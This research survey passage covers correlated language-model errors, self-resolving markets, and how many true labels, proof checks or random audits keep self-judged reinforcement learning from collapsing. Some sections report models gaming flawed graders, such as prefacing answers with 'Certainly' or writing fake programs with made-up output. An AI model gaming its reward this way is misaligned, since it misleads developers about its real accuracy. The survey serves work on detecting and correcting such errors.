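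Language models may not be varied enough to serve as independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so choosing more accurate models could make the problem worse.

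A self-resolving market assumes that participants' information is independent given the truth, and a shared bias violates this assumption. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, but all the participants have read the same misleading article and report 10%, except for one trader who knows better and reports 2%. If the final report is still 10%, she loses 0.084 under the payment formula. In a market that settled on the real outcome, the same report would earn her 0.051 on average. She could profit from honesty in the self-resolving market only if later participants moved towards her estimate, and the article would give most of them a reason not to.

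More participants or a better formula can't solve this in general. If everyone made the same reports about an event that really did have a 10% chance, a payment rule that uses only the reports would have to pay the same amounts, so it can't reward the trader for knowing which case she is in. Even occasionally settling the market on the real outcome would help. If there were a 10% chance of that, and she expected the final report to stay at 10% otherwise, her most profitable report would be 9.2%. That is still far from her own estimate of 2%, but she would now profit from moving the market in the right direction.

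## Adding true outcomes to a training loop: how many, which ones and at what cost

If a prediction market settles one contract in ten on the real event, an honest trader has some reason to correct a shared mistake. Developers can likewise supply true answers to a small share of the questions used in training. These labels cost money, so several research groups have measured how few are enough. Their results range from 1% of the questions to half of all training steps, depending largely on the kind of error the labels have to correct.

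### One true answer in a hundred

When Rentschler and Roberts rewarded a model for its own verdicts on school maths problems, accuracy eventually collapsed, and averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse. They then showed the judge the correct answers to a fraction of the questions before it graded the model's answers. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the questions were labelled this way, and slipped only slightly with 1%, or about one question per training update.

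This small number of labels may have been enough because the model used the same reassuring phrases on every question, so penalising them on a few made it use them less on the others.

The form of the reward probably helped too. It was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "Yes", which penalizes a confident rejection heavily. Suppose that on an unlabelled question a polished wrong answer gets a "Yes" probability of 99% and a plain correct one gets 90%. The wrong answer leads by log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1. On a labelled question the wrong answer might get 0.1% and the correct one 99%, so the correct answer leads by 6.9. One labelled question then has about three quarters as much influence as the 99 unlabelled ones together. Many training algorithms rescale the rewards so that every question counts about equally, which would remove this advantage and could give the true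 outcomes too little weight. Rentschler and Roberts left that step out.

Other errors need far more true answers. In the experiment with planted grading errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the model worked out sums, and a single word fooled the grader. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound working, and its progress stalled early. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a computer program, made up the program's output, and lost nearly all its accuracy.

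They then replaced the flawed grader with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct grader in one training step out of ten mostly fixed the stalling but only slowed the collapse. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it in every second step. At 64 new problems per step, the correct grader has to grade 3,200 problems over a full run of 500 steps in the first case and 16,000 in the second.

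In most cases the model kept using the word after this treatment, but learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed grader then passed close to 100% of its answers. Because equal rewards provide no training signal, the model learned only from the steps with the correct grader. The true answers corrected the model but left the grader's flaw in place.

### Proofs in place of an answer key

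Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of what self-generated rewards lose. One of their examples, *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), needs no answer key. A model answers each maths problem eight times, and a separate system translates the most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in the proof-checking language Lean. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward. The table gives average scores on nine tests of maths, programming and general ability.

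| Starting model | Majority vote | Proof-checked vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

Training with the proof check matched training on true answers, although the check was far from perfect. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Lean rarely accepts an invalid proof, but a valid proof doesn't show that the answer is correct if the translated statement doesn't match the original problem.

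A proof can fail because the answer is wrong or because the system couldn't prove a correct one. When a proof fails, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the most common of the remaining answers. If five of eight responses give the unproven answer, two agree on another and one gives a third, their rewards are about 0.00, +0.11 and −0.20 respectively. These rewards still come from a vote without outside information, but they give a correct runner-up a chance to recover. Giving no reward after a failed proof worked less well for all three models, with averages of 33.48, 30.63 and 43.23.

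Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed, and report that this did worse than ordinary voting, with an average of 34.16 against 41.42 for the largest model. This is odd, because rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is ordinary voting. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, the gap suggests that results vary a lot from run to run, which is also a reason to be cautious about the close match in the table.

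A much weaker check can still help if it only adjusts the vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers a checking tool approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse.

### Labels for a fifth of the problems

Where no automatic check exists, developers have to buy labels and choose which problems to label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 17,000 maths problems, with true answers for 20% of them. Training collapsed when they chose the 20% at random and used majority votes for the rest. It also collapsed when they chose the problems on which the model's answers varied most, or those on which it was least confident.

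They argue that a label is worth buying if it would change what the model learns. They compute the training signals for a group of responses, scaled by the group's average and standard deviation as in the earlier voting experiments, once from the majority vote and once from the true answer, and measure the distance between the two sets:

gap = √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Here Aᵢ is response i's signal under the true answer, and Ãᵢ is its signal under the vote. The table shows this calculation for eight responses.

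| Votes among eight responses | Gap |
|---|---|
| Majority is right | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Wrong majority of 5, nobody right | 2.83 |
| Wrong 2, right 1, five other answers | 4.41 |
| Wrong 5, right 2, one other answer | 5.28 |
| Wrong 7, right 1 | 5.66 |

A label helps most when only a few of the eight responses are right and most agree on the same wrong answer. Once all eight agree on a wrong answer, the label has no effect, because there is no right response to reward. Labels therefore have to be added before the responses reach that point.

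Computing the gap requires the label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the spread of votes and response length. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority vote on the 10% or 25% of problems where the vote seems most reliable, gets labels for the 20% with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest. The table gives average scores on six maths tests. The "true gap" column shows the results of using the actual gap to choose which problems to label. That version, like the random one, used majority votes for all the other problems.

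| Starting model | No labels | 20% at random | 20% by true gap | CARE (20%) | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.18 | 22.86 | 22.76 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.03 | 32.15 | 34.95 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.52 | 35.46 | 39.51 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

Targeting helped the two larger models, but CARE beat even perfect targeting, so much of its benefit must come from dropping doubtful votes. Training only on problems chosen at random for labelling also worked better than adding majority votes to them. On a set of logic puzzles, CARE kept no votes for the smallest model and still scored 21.02, about the same as the 20.85 from labelling everything. Combining randomly chosen labels with votes scored 6.40. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more by discarding bad rewards than by carefully choosing which problems to label.

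CARE can also leave errors uncorrected, because it gets labels only for problems where its classifier rates the vote as unreliable. If the classifier rates a wrong vote as reliable, no label arrives to correct the vote or the classifier. Checking a few random problems whose votes were rated reliable would expose such mistakes.

### What a random audit can find

The number of checks needed to find an error depends on how common it is. If an error appears in a share e of outputs, n random checks all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 5%, so

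n = log 0.05 / log(1 − e)

which is roughly 3/e for small e. An error in 1% of outputs needs about 300 checks. A developer who audits 1% of all outputs would have to produce some 30,000 of them first. For an error in one output per thousand, the figures are 3,000 checks and 300,000 outputs.

But errors that earn a reward don't stay rare. Suppose a training run produces 256 outputs per step, as in Egashira and colleagues' work, and developers audit 1% of them. If an error stays in 1% of outputs, they would need about 117 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. If it starts at 1% and its share doubles every ten steps, they would need about 32 steps, but by then the error would be in about 9% of outputs.

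The auditors' false-alarm rate also has to be lower than the error rate they are trying to measure. If 1% of outputs are wrong and auditors mistakenly reject 2% of the good ones, 300 checks will produce about six false alarms alongside three real errors. The software maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of patches that other maintainers had already accepted, so a review like theirs couldn't measure an error rate of 1%.

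### Correcting a judge's average

Audits can also correct an average score. The developer takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average audited error, meaning the true score minus the judge's score:

corrected average = judge's average + average of (true − judged)

In Zhou's self-judging loop, the judge passed 94% of answers after training, but the model's real accuracy was 20%. A random audit would have found an average error of about −0.74, and adding that to the judge's 0.94 gives the real accuracy of 0.20. With 300 checks, this estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the developer would get a figure roughly between 15% and 25%.

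The judge adds nothing in that case. Ignoring its verdicts and counting the correct answers among the 300 would give a standard error of 2.3 points. A more accurate judge would help. If it were wrong on 5% of answers, equally often in each direction, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points. Reaching that without the judge would take more than three times as many checks.

Shen and colleagues make estimates from a small audit slightly more accurate by estimating how often the judge accepts good and bad outputs and ruling out implausible values. Their method adds some bias but reduces random error. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they estimated separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

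A judge can be right on average and still make errors that matter for training. Suppose it overrates long answers by 0.2 and underrates short ones by 0.2, and half the answers are long. Its average error is zero, but a model trained on its scores will learn to write long answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human labels to correct a judge's confidence within many groups at once, such as pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. On five datasets, this reduced the biases and made the judge's choices more accurate. The method can find some groups by itself, but its guarantee is stronger for biases that the developer names.

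### Checking some outputs more than others

An estimate of the overall error needs random checks, while repairing a model calls for checks where they will change the most. A developer can do both with the same budget by auditing suspicious outputs more often and correcting for it afterwards. If an output had probability π of being audited, its error counts 1/π times:

average error = (1/N) · Σ (errorᵢ/πᵢ)

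where N is the number of all outputs and the sum runs over the audited ones.

Suppose a judge has accepted 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 look suspicious. Half of the suspicious answers and 2% of the other 9,000 are wrong, which makes 680 wrong answers, or 6.8%. The developer audits 200 suspicious answers and 100 of the others, and finds about 100 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw error rate in the audit is 34%, five times the true rate, because the audit oversamples suspicious answers. To correct for this, the developer counts each error in the suspicious group 5 times (1,000/200) and each error in the other group 90 times (9,000/100). The estimate is then (500 + 180)/10,000, or 6.8%.

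Weighting lets rare finds have a large effect on the estimate. If the developer instead spends 290 checks on suspicious answers and only 10 on the rest, each error found among those 10 counts as 900. About 82% of such audits would find no errors among those 10 and put the overall error rate near 5%. Most of the others would find one and put it near 14%. The method is right on average, but almost every individual audit would be misleading. Weighting also can't make up for missing information about outputs that have no chance of being audited.

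The targeted part of the budget can go to repairing faulty tests. Gupta and Joshi report a study that checked 16 programs for each programming task to find tests that accepted wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half the false acceptances.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many real records contain outcomes only for the options someone chose. For example, a company that runs only the projects it ranks highest can't learn whether the ones it rejected would have done better.

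Forecasters can exploit the fact that some forecasts are never checked against an outcome. In a decision market, traders forecast how well each possible action would turn out, and the organiser takes the action with the best forecast. Bets on the other actions are cancelled, because nobody will find out how they would have gone. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that these rules don't always reward honest forecasts.

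Suppose the market gives action A a 70% chance of success and B a 40% chance. A trader agrees about A but knows that B's chance is 65%. The market pays her by how much she improves the Brier score. If she only raises B to 65%, the organiser still picks A and she earns nothing. If she also falsely lowers A to 60%, the organiser picks B, the worse action. She then earns an expected 0.0625 for correcting B, and nobody tests her false estimate of A.

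*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem by Yiling Chen and co-authors that such a market makes honesty strictly best only if every action has some chance of being taken. The organiser might take the best-looking action 90% of the time and the other one 10%, and divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. The trader then expects 0.0625 from B whatever she says about A, and lying about A lowers her expected payment by 0.01.

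This is the same weighting as in the audit, and it has the same drawback. If the organiser takes B, the trader wins 2.4 or loses 2.6, for an expected gain of 0.06. The organiser also has to take the worse action one time in ten. Taking it less often would make the payments vary even more, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. That paper proposes having traders forecast a related quantity instead, so that the organiser can always take the best action. *Eliciting Social Knowledge* describes another exception, in which people report at the same time without seeing one another's forecasts. Nobody can then be sure which action will be chosen, and that uncertainty replaces the random choice.

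### Training on questions that have since resolved

Forecasting avoids this problem because the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone predicted. We can therefore use one outcome to grade any number of forecasts, including those of a model that didn't exist when the question was asked. By contrast, a review of one software patch is of little use for judging the different patches that a later model will write.

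Developers can therefore avoid the wait by training on questions that have already resolved, as long as the model doesn't know the answers. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions from a prediction market along with news headlines, and rewarded it according to the outcomes. It matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy and became much better calibrated. In simulated trading on Polymarket, its bets returned more than 10%.

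*Do Your Own Research* (2026) let a larger model search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

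That difference is far too small to rank the two models. If the variant uses the ordinary scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25, neither model forecast well on these questions. The improvement in calibration during training is the more useful result.

Leaked answers are the main danger. A search engine may return an article written after the event, or a page with an old date and new text. The model is then rewarded for finding the answer, which doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet. Even small leaks matter when scores are this close, because knowing the answers to just 1% of the questions would improve a model's score from 0.254 to about 0.2515, more than the gap between the two models. *Do Your Own Research* uses several layers of filters to remove anything published after a question's cutoff date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025),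 which generates training questions in bulk from daily news, also lists leaks through online search among the known pitfalls of testing forecasters on past events.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Its 680 questions for reinforcement learning existed before training began and resolved only after it ended, so no search could have found the answers. This also meant the outcomes could not serve as rewards, so training relied on a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. Once the questions resolved, researchers could check the outcomes to see whether the rubric had rewarded good forecasting.

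Outcomes are also noisy. An event with a 70% chance is recorded as 1 or 0, and neither is close to 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of heavily traded prediction markets, which makes sense when questions are scarce. It takes about 84 similar questions for the average outcome to get as close to the true probability as a price that is always 5 points off.

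Training on more questions would eventually average out the noise in the outcomes, but not the error in the prices. On Intrade, events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and a model trained to match those prices would learn to predict 20% for such events. A developer could train on prices first and switch to outcomes as they accumulate, or use outcomes to measure the error in the prices.

### When no outcome is affordable

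Some outcomes take too much work to collect in large numbers. The researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues spent 103 hours on each, so an audit of 300 ideas would take about 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years of full-time work. For questions about the distant future, the outcome can't be obtained in time at any price. Setting a date for the outcome was enough to move the prices of twin shares, but a date alone would give a training loop no signal.

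Developers then need a substitute for true outcomes, such as a judge that has to solve the problem before grading an answer, or early results from a small version of an experiment. Before trusting the substitute, they should compare it with true outcomes on at least some cases. This takes fewer cases than finding a rare error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a quick score and the final result, they would need about 85 finished projects. Those projects would still take nearly 9,000 hours, but the comparison could serve many later training runs. The projects would have to include some that the quick score rated badly, as Si and colleagues' did.

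Accuracy on a fixed set of cases is only a rough guide to how well a substitute for true outcomes will work in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a checker that was far more accurate than a standard one added only 0.8 points when it provided the reward. In a third, a reward model withstood deliberate attacks but failed once a policy trained against it.

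Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training, and recording true scores alongside the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small task that shows why the true scores have to come from a source other than the checker. A model must write 12 digits, but the checker looks at only the last two. A correct answer and a wrong answer with the right last two digits earn the same reward, so only an audit of the full answer can tell them apart.

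Researchers can also validate a substitute on a related task that has known answers. Rentschler and Roberts wanted a model to answer from the text it was given, even when the text contradicted what it had learned. They trained one version on correct answers alone and another on correct answers plus the model's own judgment of whether the text supported its answer. On a separate test made of texts with false claims, adding this judgment raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4%. But on the kinds of questions used in training, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one set of them it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. They could detect the gain and the losses only because they had correct answers for both the separate test and the training kinds of questions.
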